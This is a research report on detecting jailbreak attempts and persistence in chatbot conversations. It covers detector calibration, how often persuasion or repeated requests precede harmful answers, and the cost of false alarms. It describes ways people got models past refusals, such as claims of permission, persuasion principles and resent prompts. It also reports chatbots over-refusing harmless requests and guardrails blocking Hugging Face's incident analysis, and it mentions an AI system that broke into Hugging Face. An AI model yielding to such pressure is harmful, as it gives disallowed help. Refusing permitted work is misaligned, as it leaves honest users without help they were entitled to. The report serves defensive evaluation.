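GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, uses the gradient without training anything. It pairs the user's message with a short agreeing reply and calculates the gradient for that reply. On certain parameters, harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. GradSafe averages the gradients from known harmful requests into a reference vector g, then scores a new message x by its cosine similarity to the reference:

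score(x) = cos(gradient(x), g)

This takes one calculation and generates no text, so it can run before the chatbot replies. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and usually only the developer of a proprietary model has that.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested the method on longer exchanges. They scored groups of one or more consecutive user messages and used the highest score for the whole conversation. They also tried scoring all the user messages together. They left out the chatbot's replies, so the scores couldn't take into account whether the chatbot had already refused a request.

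With groups of three messages, the method separated 537 jailbreak conversations written by people from 183 synthetic harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when 2,000 conversations from WildChat replaced the synthetic ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of those from WildChat.

The two harmless sets differ in length as well as realism. The synthetic conversations mostly had just two turns, while Sheta and colleagues chose WildChat conversations that matched the length of the jailbreaks. They also found some jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests in the WildChat sample and left them in, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. Even allowing for both issues, a 90.9% flag rate is far too high to be usable.

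The next table gives the AUROC against WildChat for two open-weight models.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Adding context made detection worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one, much as they would in a plain average. But on Qwen, scoring everything together worked best and no setting did much better than chance, so dilution can't be the full explanation. Even the best Llama setting caught only 50.8% of jailbreaks at a 10% false-positive rate, and it did no better than chance on successful escalation conversations generated by another program.

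In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), another detector did better when it scored each user message together with all the earlier ones instead of alone. The false-positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, and the share of missed jailbreaks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. These percentages fit a small test of 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless, in which false alarms would have fallen from 42 to 18. A false-positive rate of 22% would still be far too high for most services.

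These results don't really contradict each other, because each detector combines the messages differently. When Hu and colleagues replaced attention with a plain average, recall fell by more than 16 percentage points, even though both versions received the same turns. An operator who gives a detector more of the conversation should therefore check that it can use the extra text.

### Setting a threshold that survives real traffic

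The change from 8.7% to 90.9% is an extreme case of a common problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls the missing property "calibration transfer", meaning that a threshold keeps roughly the same false-positive rate when the harmless conversations change. AUROC can't measure this because it depends only on how a detector ranks conversations. If every score in a new service were 0.2 higher, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would flag many more people.

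Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This is better than using synthetic chats, but an escape-room company's customers probably don't write like WildChat users either. The company could score 10,000 of its own recent conversations and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which would also flag 0.1%. If almost all the conversations are harmless, the false-positive rate will be close to 0.1%. Staff can check this by reading the ten flagged conversations.

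Detectors that take the highest score in a conversation may also need different thresholds for conversations of different lengths. Suppose a harmless message has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the errors are independent, a conversation with three user messages has a 3% chance of a false alarm, and one with thirty has a 26% chance. A single threshold would mostly flag the customers who talk to the chatbot longest.

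## How often these patterns precede harmful answers

The weight a detector should give to a claim of authority or a repeated request depends partly on how often harmful answers follow. Published percentages are easy to misread because the same conversations can yield several percentages. For example, a chatbot might give harmful answers to half of the users who repeat a refused request, even though most of its harmful answers go to users who asked only once.

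### One table, three quantities

Suppose a language school's chatbot may explain grammar but not give out answers to the weekly quiz. The school reads 10,000 threads and sorts them by whether the student asked for an answer and claimed to be a teacher (the counts are invented).

| What the student did | Answer supplied | No answer supplied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for an answer and claimed to be a teacher | 20 | 80 | 100 |
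| Asked for an answer without the claim | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Didn't ask for an answer | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

The follow-on rate is the share of threads with a given pattern in which the chatbot then gives a harmful answer. Here, it did so in 20 of the 100 threads with the claim, or 20%.

Coverage is the share of harmful answers that the pattern preceded. The claim appeared in 20 of the 110 threads (18%) in which the chatbot supplied an answer.

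Lift is how much the pattern raises the chance of a harmful answer. Students who made the claim got an answer 20% of the time, and those who asked without making it got one 10% of the time, so the lift is 10 percentage points.

If a detector flagged exactly the threads in the top row, and the school counted a thread as harmful only when the chatbot supplied an answer, the follow-on rate would be the detector's precision and coverage would be its recall. Lift measures how much the claim adds to the request itself as a predictor of an answer. If the chatbot had given answers to 20% of the people who asked, whether or not they made the claim, the follow-on rate would still be 20%, but the lift would be zero.

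Lift also depends on the comparison group. Against all 9,900 other threads, where the chatbot supplied an answer in 90 (0.9%), the claim appears to multiply the risk by 22. Most of that difference arises because almost none of the other students asked for an answer.

The effect of persisting after a refusal is harder to measure fairly. A student who gets the answer the first time has no reason to ask again, and one who accepts a refusal usually gets no answer later. Comparing students who persisted with students who didn't therefore mixes the effect of asking again with the effect of the chatbot's first response. It is more informative to compare attempts, for instance by checking whether a second request for the same answer succeeds more often than a first one.

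### Story requests in WildChat

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from Deshmukh and colleagues, who also examined what people do after a refusal. They grouped story prompts with similar wording and arranged each group into an edit tree. The earliest prompt is the root, and each later prompt's parent is the earlier prompt it most resembles.

Suppose someone asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, then for a version in which the keeper has a dog. Next they drop the dog and move the original story to a mountain hut. The first prompt is the parent of both later prompts, so the tree has two branches. A chronological list would show the third prompt as an edit of the second.

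The researchers built 24,291 of these trees. Half contain three prompts or fewer, but the largest has 1,811. Nearly all the links join prompts from different threads.

Among prompts on sensitive topics, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends, in which the user sent essentially the same text again within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. The researchers compared each user's behaviour in the two situations and balanced the trees so that a few very active people would not dominate the result.

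These two percentages measure how a refusal affects the user. They don't measure follow-on rate, coverage or lift, which depend on how the chatbot responds to a resend. They do show that users don't always repeat a prompt because it was refused. Someone who liked a story, for example, may want another version. The 17% also leaves out users who reworded the request or added a reason, so it understates refusal persistence as a whole.

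On average, about 36% of a user's resends escaped refusal. This is the study's closest figure to a follow-on rate, but it gives each user equal weight, regardless of how many times they resent. If one person resends 90 times and escapes refusal 9 times, and another resends twice and escapes once, their average is 30%, although only 10 of the 92 resends (11%) escaped. An operator therefore can't multiply 36% by the number of resends in its logs to estimate how many will get an answer.

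An escaped refusal also doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer. The first refusal may have been a mistake that the later answer corrected. The chatbot may have written a tamer story than the user wanted. WildGuard, the classifier that detected refusals, may have mislabelled one of the replies. To turn the 36% into a rate of harmful answers, someone would have to judge each answer against a stated policy.

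The 36% figure also doesn't show that repetition makes a chatbot more likely to answer. Chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a prompt they refuse only some of the time will sometimes get through on a second try by chance. In the same data, the chatbots refused about 23% of sexually explicit or similar prompts and let about 77% through. That group doesn't exactly match the one behind the 36%, but the comparison suggests that a prompt resent after a refusal is less likely to get an answer than an ordinary explicit prompt. This makes sense because the prompts a chatbot has already refused tend to be the ones it is most likely to refuse.

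Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of the trees with a jailbreak prompt, the first such prompt was the root, so it came before any refusal recorded in the tree. They conclude that people typically try a jailbreak at the outset, not in reaction to a refusal. If that is right, a detector that checks only after a refusal will start too late in most of these cases.

The true share is probably lower, though, because the method can miss links between prompts. Suppose a chatbot refuses a prompt of 100 tokens, and the user sends it again with 150 tokens of new text. The two versions share 98 of 248 three-token sequences, a similarity of 0.40, which is below the cut-off of 0.5. The method would then treat the second version as the root of a new tree, even though the user sent it in reaction to a refusal. Some of the prompts may also not be jailbreaks, since they were labelled by a language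 model whose precision averaged 0.72 across the six kinds of prompt component it had to recognise.

A long series of edits doesn't always mean that a user is struggling with refusals. Even among trees without any refusals, those with explicit prompts were 1.54 times as large as other trees from the same users. The researchers interpret this as sustained interest in the topic.

These findings cover only fiction. The prompts were in English, at least 20 words long, and sent to OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, which are now old. WildChat's users agreed to publish their conversations in exchange for free access, and some may have come to send disallowed prompts without using their own accounts. People who want a forbidden quiz answer or help with a crime may behave differently from people who want an explicit story.

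### Logs that criminals left exposed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from AI coding tools. Unlike Deshmukh and colleagues, who looked for attempts among ordinary users, Talos started with people it had identified as malicious and examined how they had obtained help. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

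Talos found little technical sophistication. Usually the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Axios adds that these claims often came after an initial refusal. By this report's definitions, many of the threads contained a persuasion tactic, refusal persistence or both.

Talos started with misuse and looked back at what preceded it, so this is evidence about coverage. But we can't calculate how often a claim of permission worked from "most of the time" without the number of requests, refusals and claims. The sample also over-represents careless people, since careful ones don't leave their logs online, and it may over-represent people who kept using the models because they got something useful from them.

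Lift can't be calculated either, because the logs don't include a comparison group of honest users. Security professionals test systems with permission every day and have good reason to mention that permission. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are in a difficult position because they have to support this work.

In one case, a model repeatedly pushed back against an operator of attack tools, but only after it had given him a basic version of what he wanted. A detector that started its record at the first refusal would classify his later messages as failed attempts and miss the earlier success. The detector should therefore also check the replies before a refusal.

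### Experiments on persuasion tactics

To measure lift properly, researchers need two sets of conversations that differ only in whether they use the tactic. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did this for seven principles of persuasion, Cialdini's original six plus unity, a later addition that appeals to a shared identity. They paired each message that used a principle with a control message of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out or neutralised it.

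The researchers sent both kinds of message to GPT-4o mini with one of two requests, to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They ran each combination of principle, request and version 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. They checked a smaller sample of a language model's judgments by hand, then used that model to judge whether the chatbot had complied.

Wharton now calls the experiment preliminary on its page about it. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three newer models with reasoning switched on, so each model worked through the request before replying. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version.

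| | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Requests | An insult and a regulated drug | Six regulated substances |
| Conversations | 28,000 | 126,000 |
| Rating | Complied or not | No, partial or full compliance |
| Compliance without the principle | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Compliance with the principle | 72.0% | 51.3% |
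| Lift, in percentage points | 38.7 | 16.0 |

In the newer experiment, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The researchers warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the size of each effect depended heavily on wording.

The smaller lift in 2026 suggests that newer models resist persuasion better. Meincke and colleagues also attribute part of the difference to the insult, which they consider an easier request, but their earlier results don't support this explanation well. In 2025, the lift was 39.3 points for the insult and 38.0 points for the drug, so leaving out the insult would barely have changed the overall lift. The choice of requests did matter, however, because the average lift fell to about 28 points when the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs to the 2025 experiment.

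Ceiling and floor effects also limit lift. In 2025, the control messages for the drug request got an answer between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on their other wording. Where the rate was already 99.9%, no tactic could raise it much. In a pilot test with the larger GPT-4o, about half of the cases showed the same effects.

The researchers in the 2026 experiment avoided these limits by first testing many substances and keeping only those for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it means that 51.3% isn't a forecast for a live service. If a chatbot always refuses a request, the follow-on rate is zero whatever reason the user gives.

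The ratings also contain some error. In 2026, the language-model judge used a three-level scale because newer models often answer in part, for instance by naming ingredients without quantities. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, so it mostly put replies in a similar order to theirs but often chose a different level. An operator whose policy forbids even partial answers would want to know how well the judge separates "partial" from "none".

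Neither experiment can measure coverage, because the researchers decided how many conversations would contain a tactic. In 2025 it was half of them. The chatbot complied in about 10,080 conversations with a principle and 4,660 without one, so a principle preceded 68% of the compliant replies. If only 5% of conversations had contained one, and the compliance rates had stayed the same, the figure would have been

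(0.05 × 72.0) / (0.05 × 72.0 + 0.95 × 33.3) = 10%

The chatbot's susceptibility is identical in both calculations. Coverage differs only because fewer users try to persuade it.

These experiments measure how a tactic changes the chatbot's reply and provide no evidence about whether the user is honest. In the crossword example, readers who claimed to edit the puzzle page were slightly less likely to be cheating than others who asked for the answer. The claim might still make the chatbot more likely to give cheaters the answer. An operator can therefore have a good reason to make the chatbot ignore unverified claims, even with no good reason to suspect the people who make them.

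The lift is most useful to a detector before the chatbot replies, when a tactic is one of the few available signs that the reply may go wrong. After the chatbot replies, the content of the reply is much stronger evidence than the tactic.

### Four rounds of medical questions

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) followed each request over four rounds, whereas the Wharton conversations were short. Each conversation opened with one of 466 questions that patients might ask a chatbot, where a careless answer could be harmful. In the next three rounds, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It read the conversation so far and kept pressing, for example by adding urgency or claiming authority.

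GPT-4o-mini also rated the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation of the medical safety policy). Sheoran and Hao counted a score of 3 or more as unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe replies in each round for two chatbots tested with the same simulated user.

| Chatbot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
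| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

In the first round, the difference between the two chatbots was no larger than chance could explain. By the fourth, one gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as the other. How often persuasion tactics or repeated attempts precede harmful answers therefore depends on the chatbot, and an operator that replaces its model should expect the old estimates to be wrong, perhaps by a lot.

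The size of the change also depends on the simulated user. When Sheoran and Hao used follow-up messages written in advance, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's replies that were unsafe rose from 34.5% in the first round to 58.6% in the fourth.

The percentages describe replies, not whole conversations. If a conversation counted as harmful whenever any reply in it was unsafe, at least 31.8% of Claude's conversations would be harmful, because that many had an unsafe reply in the first round alone. Claude's rate had fallen to 4.1% by the last round, but users had already received the earlier unsafe replies.

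We also estimate from the percentages that Claude gave about 348 unsafe replies over the four rounds, including 148 (43%) in the first, before any pressure. GPT-4.1-mini gave about 1,253, including 162 (13%) in the first round. A detector that relied only on persistence and persuasion would have had nothing to detect in that round.

Sheoran and Hao read Claude's replies and found that 0.9% of first replies and 38.8% of fourth replies explicitly pointed out the manipulation. Meincke and colleagues also found that the reasoning of the newer models they tested sometimes mentioned a persuasion attempt. A detector can easily use such remarks as an extra signal, although they may be wrong.

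The test has two weaknesses as a measure of lift. The simulated user applied pressure in every conversation. No comparison group continued neutrally for four rounds, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the pressure and how much from the conversation getting longer. The simulated user also continued whether or not the chatbot had refused, so some follow-ups came after an unsafe answer and weren't refusal persistence.

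Sheoran and Hao also report no human check of the ratings, and the same model wrote the user's messages and judged the replies. The judge received only the latest message and reply, so if a chatbot wrote "Yes, that amount is fine", the judge's input might not have shown which amount was meant. These problems could make the reported rates too high or too low.

In other tests, results also varied over a conversation and between models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 in the first round to 6.5 in the second and 5.5 in the third. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report. Depending on the model, jailbreak attempts succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time over several messages and 2.2% to 64.9% of the time in a single message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report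 finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

### When the user declines help

A user can also pressure a chatbot without wanting anything disallowed. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, studied people who tell a chatbot they are thinking about suicide and then turn down its advice to seek help from someone else. They may simply be frightened or tired of explaining themselves, and turning down the advice is not a jailbreak attempt.

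The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts. The user declined each time the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a trusted friend, until the chatbot replied without recommending any or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

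All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. In at least half of their conversations, eight of them stopped recommending it as soon as the user declined once. In 698 of the 2,550 conversations (27.4%), the chatbot was still recommending help after the user had declined ten times. In the rest, it had given at least one reply without a recommendation.

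Two language models judged whether each reply contained a recommendation, one during the conversations and another afterwards, and they agreed on 98.6% of replies. A member of the team also coded 100 replies on several questions without seeing the second model's answers, and matched that model on 90.9% of the judgments. This is better support than Sheoran and Hao provide for their ratings, but the team used only one human rater, so it couldn't measure how much people would disagree with each other.

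The 72.6% figure measures only how often the event the researchers counted came next, and whether that event is harmful depends on the policy in force. Nepal and colleagues consider it hard to justify dropping the subject after one "no", but they leave open how long a chatbot should keep recommending help. Their results for individual chatbots show why a missing recommendation is a poor label for harm.

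| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten declines | Replies that asked about the user's safety while the user was declining | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

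Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, but its replies rarely included a question about the user's safety. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped at once, but every reply included a question about safety, and in most conversations it later recommended help again. A detector that flagged every reply without a recommendation would flag Claude constantly and Gemini hardly ever, but this would be weak evidence of which model responded better. An operator would need to write down what a good reply contains and score each part separately.

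As in the medical test, how long a chatbot kept recommending help depended more on the chatbot than on the conversation. Depending on the chatbot, the recommendations continued through an average of 0.01 to 9.94 declines. A disclosure that included some intent to act added only 1.26 declines, compared with a passive wish to be dead. In all five product lines with two versions in the study, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will make this kind of lapse less common.

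The simulated user always declined help, so the study doesn't measure lift. Chatbots might also stop recommending help when a user accepts the advice or just keeps talking, and without those conversations we can't tell how much declining contributed. The script used the same short messages every time, while real people explain themselves and change their minds.

### What a provider would have to publish

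Chatbot providers have the conversations needed to estimate all three quantities on live traffic. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that companies keep most of these logs hidden, for privacy and competitive advantage, and that outsiders can't verify the summary statistics they release. The Anthropic figures discussed earlier don't show how often harmful output follows a persuasion tactic or a repeated request. Hu and colleagues' training data can't show this either, because it doesn't mark failed attempts.

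A provider would need to publish a table like the language school's. For each pattern, the table would show how many threads contained it and how many of those led to harmful output. It would also show how many comparable requests lacked the pattern and how many of those led to harmful output. The provider would also have to name the policy, the rater and the model version. If it linked threads from the same account, it should report how, since most of the repetition in WildChat spanned separate threads.

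Of the three quantities, coverage is the hardest to estimate, because it requires finding the harm that no pattern preceded. Suppose a provider has a million threads, and 2,000 of them contain refusal persistence (these numbers are invented too). Raters read 500 of the 2,000 and find harmful output in 25, or 5%, which suggests about 100 harmful threads in that group. They also read 20,000 of the other 998,000 threads and find one that is harmful, which suggests about 50 in total. Coverage would then be

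100 / (100 + 50) = 67%

But with only one harmful thread in a sample of 20,000, the number in the whole group could plausibly be anything from 1 to about 280 (a 95% interval). Coverage could therefore be as low as 26% or as high as 99%, even after raters have read more than 20,000 threads.

The provider can narrow this range without having raters read every thread. It can run a lightweight classifier over the threads that lack the pattern, have raters read many of those with raised scores and a smaller random sample of the rest, and weight the results by each group's true share of these threads. Without the random sample, the estimate would leave out any harm that both the pattern and the classifier miss.

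## Honest users who ask again, and the cost of false alarms

The patterns a detector looks for also appear when a chatbot refuses something it should have answered. Suppose a cookery school's chatbot has a rule against helping people start fires, so it declines to tell a student how to set a Christmas pudding alight, a normal step in the recipe. The student can't tell what went wrong, so she rephrases her question. She adds that she works as a caterer and that the pudding is for a dinner on Saturday. When the chatbot still declines, she writes that this is ridiculous.

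A detector would record an honest user's repeated request, claim of authority and claim about purpose, and it might mistake her irritation for pressure. But people who feel misunderstood usually try to clarify before they give up, and a chatbot user can do little except reword the question and explain herself. A fuller explanation can give the detector more signals to count against her.

### How CarryOnBench simulates honest users

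*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to honest users whose requests sound harmful. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 such requests and gives each one a harmless purpose.

The requests come from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests covering 45 safety categories. An earlier project, CASE-Bench, had paired each request with one safe and one unsafe situation, and 21 people judged every pairing. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the safe situation as the user's true purpose. They dropped crimes against children, where annotators judged every request unsafe whatever the situation, and three categories where the situation made little difference. "Harmless" therefore means that people judged the request safe after reading about the situation. The benchmark has no real users, so nobody had to determine whether a user was being honest.

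After the chatbot's first reply, the simulated user follows up in one of seven ways. This report adds the pudding examples and the last column to apply the labels from earlier sections.

| Kind of follow-up | Pudding example | What a detector might record |
|---|---|---|
| Benign justification | "I'm catering a dinner on Saturday" | Claims about the user and purpose |
| Benign re-asking | "How do caterers flame a pudding at the table?" | A repeat in a new frame |
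| Context switching | "Which desserts do restaurants serve alight?" | A new topic, or a narrower request |
| Pushback | "It's a pudding. Why won't you help?" | A complaint |
| Rephrasing | "What's the way to light a Christmas pudding?" | A repeat in new words |
| Delaying | "Hmm, hang on" | Nothing |
| Backchannel | "Right, okay" | Nothing |

Zheng and colleagues call the first three "benign clarifications" because they give the chatbot new information about the user's purpose. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote each message to fit its assigned kind. In a sample of 125 conversations, most annotators rated 82.1% of the messages natural. But the annotators agreed with one another barely more often than by chance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.069), so their ratings are weak evidence that real users write this way.

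Conversations ran for 4 to 12 turns, which gave the user one to five follow-ups. Each of the 14 chatbots took part in 5,970 conversations, for a total of nearly 84,000. The user clarified at least once in two thirds of the conversations, and only complained, reworded or filled a pause in the rest.

Zheng and colleagues measured usefulness with a checklist for each request, containing an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. A language model had removed items that could help someone cause harm. A conversation's usefulness is the share of the checklist that its replies together cover. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, where 4 or more means the reply contains harmful content. A conversation's harmfulness is the highest score among its replies.

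### What changed over the turns

The next table gives usefulness as a percentage of the checklist, followed by harmfulness. "Clarified" and "not clarified" refer to whole conversations. The averages in the last row weight each chatbot equally.

| Chatbot | Useful: first reply | Useful: clarified | Useful: not clarified | Harm: first reply | Harm: clarified | Harm: not clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
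| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2 | 37.0 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.0 | 45.1 | 27.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 23.3 | 61.3 | 34.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23.5 | 64.4 | 33.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.3 | 71.2 | 40.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.0 | 73.8 | 48.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
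| Qwen3 Next 80B | 30.6 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.7 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6 | 74.8 | 48.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 60.4 | 35.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

When the user stated the harmless purpose in the opening message, the first reply covered 53% of the checklist on average instead of 24%. So the chatbots had much of the information but withheld it because they misjudged the request.

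Clarifying later also helped. Chatbots covered 60% of the checklist in conversations with clarification and 35% in those without it, although they had the same range of chances to reply in both. Zheng and colleagues instead emphasise that 13 of the 14 chatbots covered more after clarification than when they received the purpose at the outset. That finding compares several replies with one, so it doesn't show that explaining gradually works better.

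Most of the change came with the first follow-up. The average reply then covered about 32% of the checklist if the user was clarifying and 17% if not, and both figures stayed fairly level. Later replies mostly repeated earlier ones. By the twelfth turn of a clarified conversation, 77.4% of the items in a reply had already appeared. An honest user who keeps asking therefore gets less and less new information, while a detector's count of her attempts keeps rising.

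The average harmfulness score for a single reply also rose, from 1.72 at the start to 2.56 with clarification and 2.01 without it. Four of the chatbots averaged 3.9 for their worst reply in clarified conversations. Scores are whole numbers, so an average that high means at least two in five of those conversations contained a reply rated 4 or 5. By that rating, an honest user can easily end up with a harmful output.

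The rating is open to doubt, though. GPT-5.2's instructions had a place for the user's request and the reply, but none for the harmless purpose, so it may have given a lower score to help that the CASE-Bench annotators would have considered safe. Earlier researchers had tested the same rating scale with GPT-4o, which agreed with people 79.3% of the time, but Zheng and colleagues report no such test for GPT-5.2.

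Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a partial or fairly full answer. A detector therefore shouldn't treat a conversation as safer just because the chatbot refused at first.

Zheng and colleagues identify three ways in which chatbots handle clarification badly: they hardly change their answers, they become more useful but much more harmful, or they repeat themselves. Their example of a chatbot that hardly changes, DeepSeek V3.1, isn't convincing, because its usefulness rose by 36.6 percentage points after clarification, more than that of either Claude model.

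### Updating and holding firm

CarryOnBench assumes that a chatbot should change its answer when the user explains, while Sheoran and Hao's medical test assumes that it should not. A chatbot that changed its answer when users added reasons would therefore usually score worse on the medical test. A chatbot trained to do well on only one of these tests would probably do badly on the other.

Both tests can be fair because the researchers decided in advance what the user wanted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless explanation might hide a harmful purpose, but say that people validated the purposes in their benchmark. That justifies their scoring, but a chatbot on a live service has only the student's word that she is a caterer.

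The two assumptions conflict less if the operator judges the answer instead of the user. The school can explain how to flame a pudding to anyone, so its chatbot doesn't need to know whether the student is a caterer. CarryOnBench's checklists work in a similar way, since they leave out information that could help someone cause harm. A chatbot that supplied only the checklist items could update fully without trusting anybody.

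The conflict remains for content that an honest professional needs and a dishonest person could misuse. When both send the same message, they can be told apart only by other evidence, such as the account, how the user reached the service, or what the user does next.

Anthropic used evidence about accounts in a misuse report covering the period up to September 2026. McPhillips writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the report describes five cases in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that one request raised no alarm at first, but Anthropic later noticed that it had come through a reselling service. Another was a grant application that appeared to be for civilian researchers, although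 the work was to take place at a military facility. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic's explanation that biology gives such users "plausible deniability", because the same research can serve good and bad ends.

This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the user writes, but it is circumstantial. An honest researcher might use a private email service or hide her location, particularly in a country where the authorities watch scientists. To find out how much a hidden location should add to a score, Anthropic would have to count how many honest customers also hide theirs.

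What the user does next is weaker evidence but easier to collect. The student's behaviour fits her explanation if she thanks the chatbot for the pudding instructions, but not if she rejects them and asks for something that no pudding requires. A detector can't use this test until the chatbot has offered a safe answer.

### Precision when harm is rare

If R is recall, F is the false-positive rate and B is the base rate, then

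precision = RB / (RB + F(1 − B))

The next table applies the recall (92.1%) and false-positive rate (2.8%) of Hu and colleagues' hierarchical detector to 100,000 conversations at three base rates. The 41.7% base rate comes from their test, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Base rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7% (the test) | 38,406 | 1,632 | 96% |
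| 1% (illustration) | 921 | 2,772 | 25% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 92 | 2,797 | 3% |

For the 1% row, the formula gives

0.921 × 0.01 / (0.921 × 0.01 + 0.028 × 0.99) = 0.25

The detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in all three rows. When 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, it catches 92 of the 100 harmful ones but raises about 30 false alarms for each correct flag. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a thirtieth of the test rate, for half its flags to be correct at that base rate and recall.

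People like the student would receive more than their share of these false alarms, because 2.8% is an average over all harmless conversations, most of which contain nothing suspicious. As calculated earlier, the rate for the harder part of Hu and colleagues' safe test set could be as high as 15%. If that rate applied to every harmless conversation on a service, precision at a base rate of 1% would be only 6%.

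### Two reports of blocked work

Safeguards can also get in the way of urgent work. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the attackers as OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They first tried leading commercial models. Their requests included large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines. They report finishing the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

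Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports that guardrails blocked the analysis. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious material or their accounts get flagged during an incident. He was speaking generally, so his comment doesn't establish that Hugging Face's accounts were flagged.

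It is unclear whether the model refused or a separate detector stopped the request before it reached the model. Hugging Face's word, "blocked", could mean either. Cisco Talos writes that the model refused, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, which names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, uses both words. None of these accounts suggests that a conversation-level detector reacted to repeated requests. The attack commands in the material were probably enough to trigger a block.

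Hugging Face promotes open models and Cisco Talos belongs to a company that sells security products, so both have commercial reasons to stress the problem. But Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

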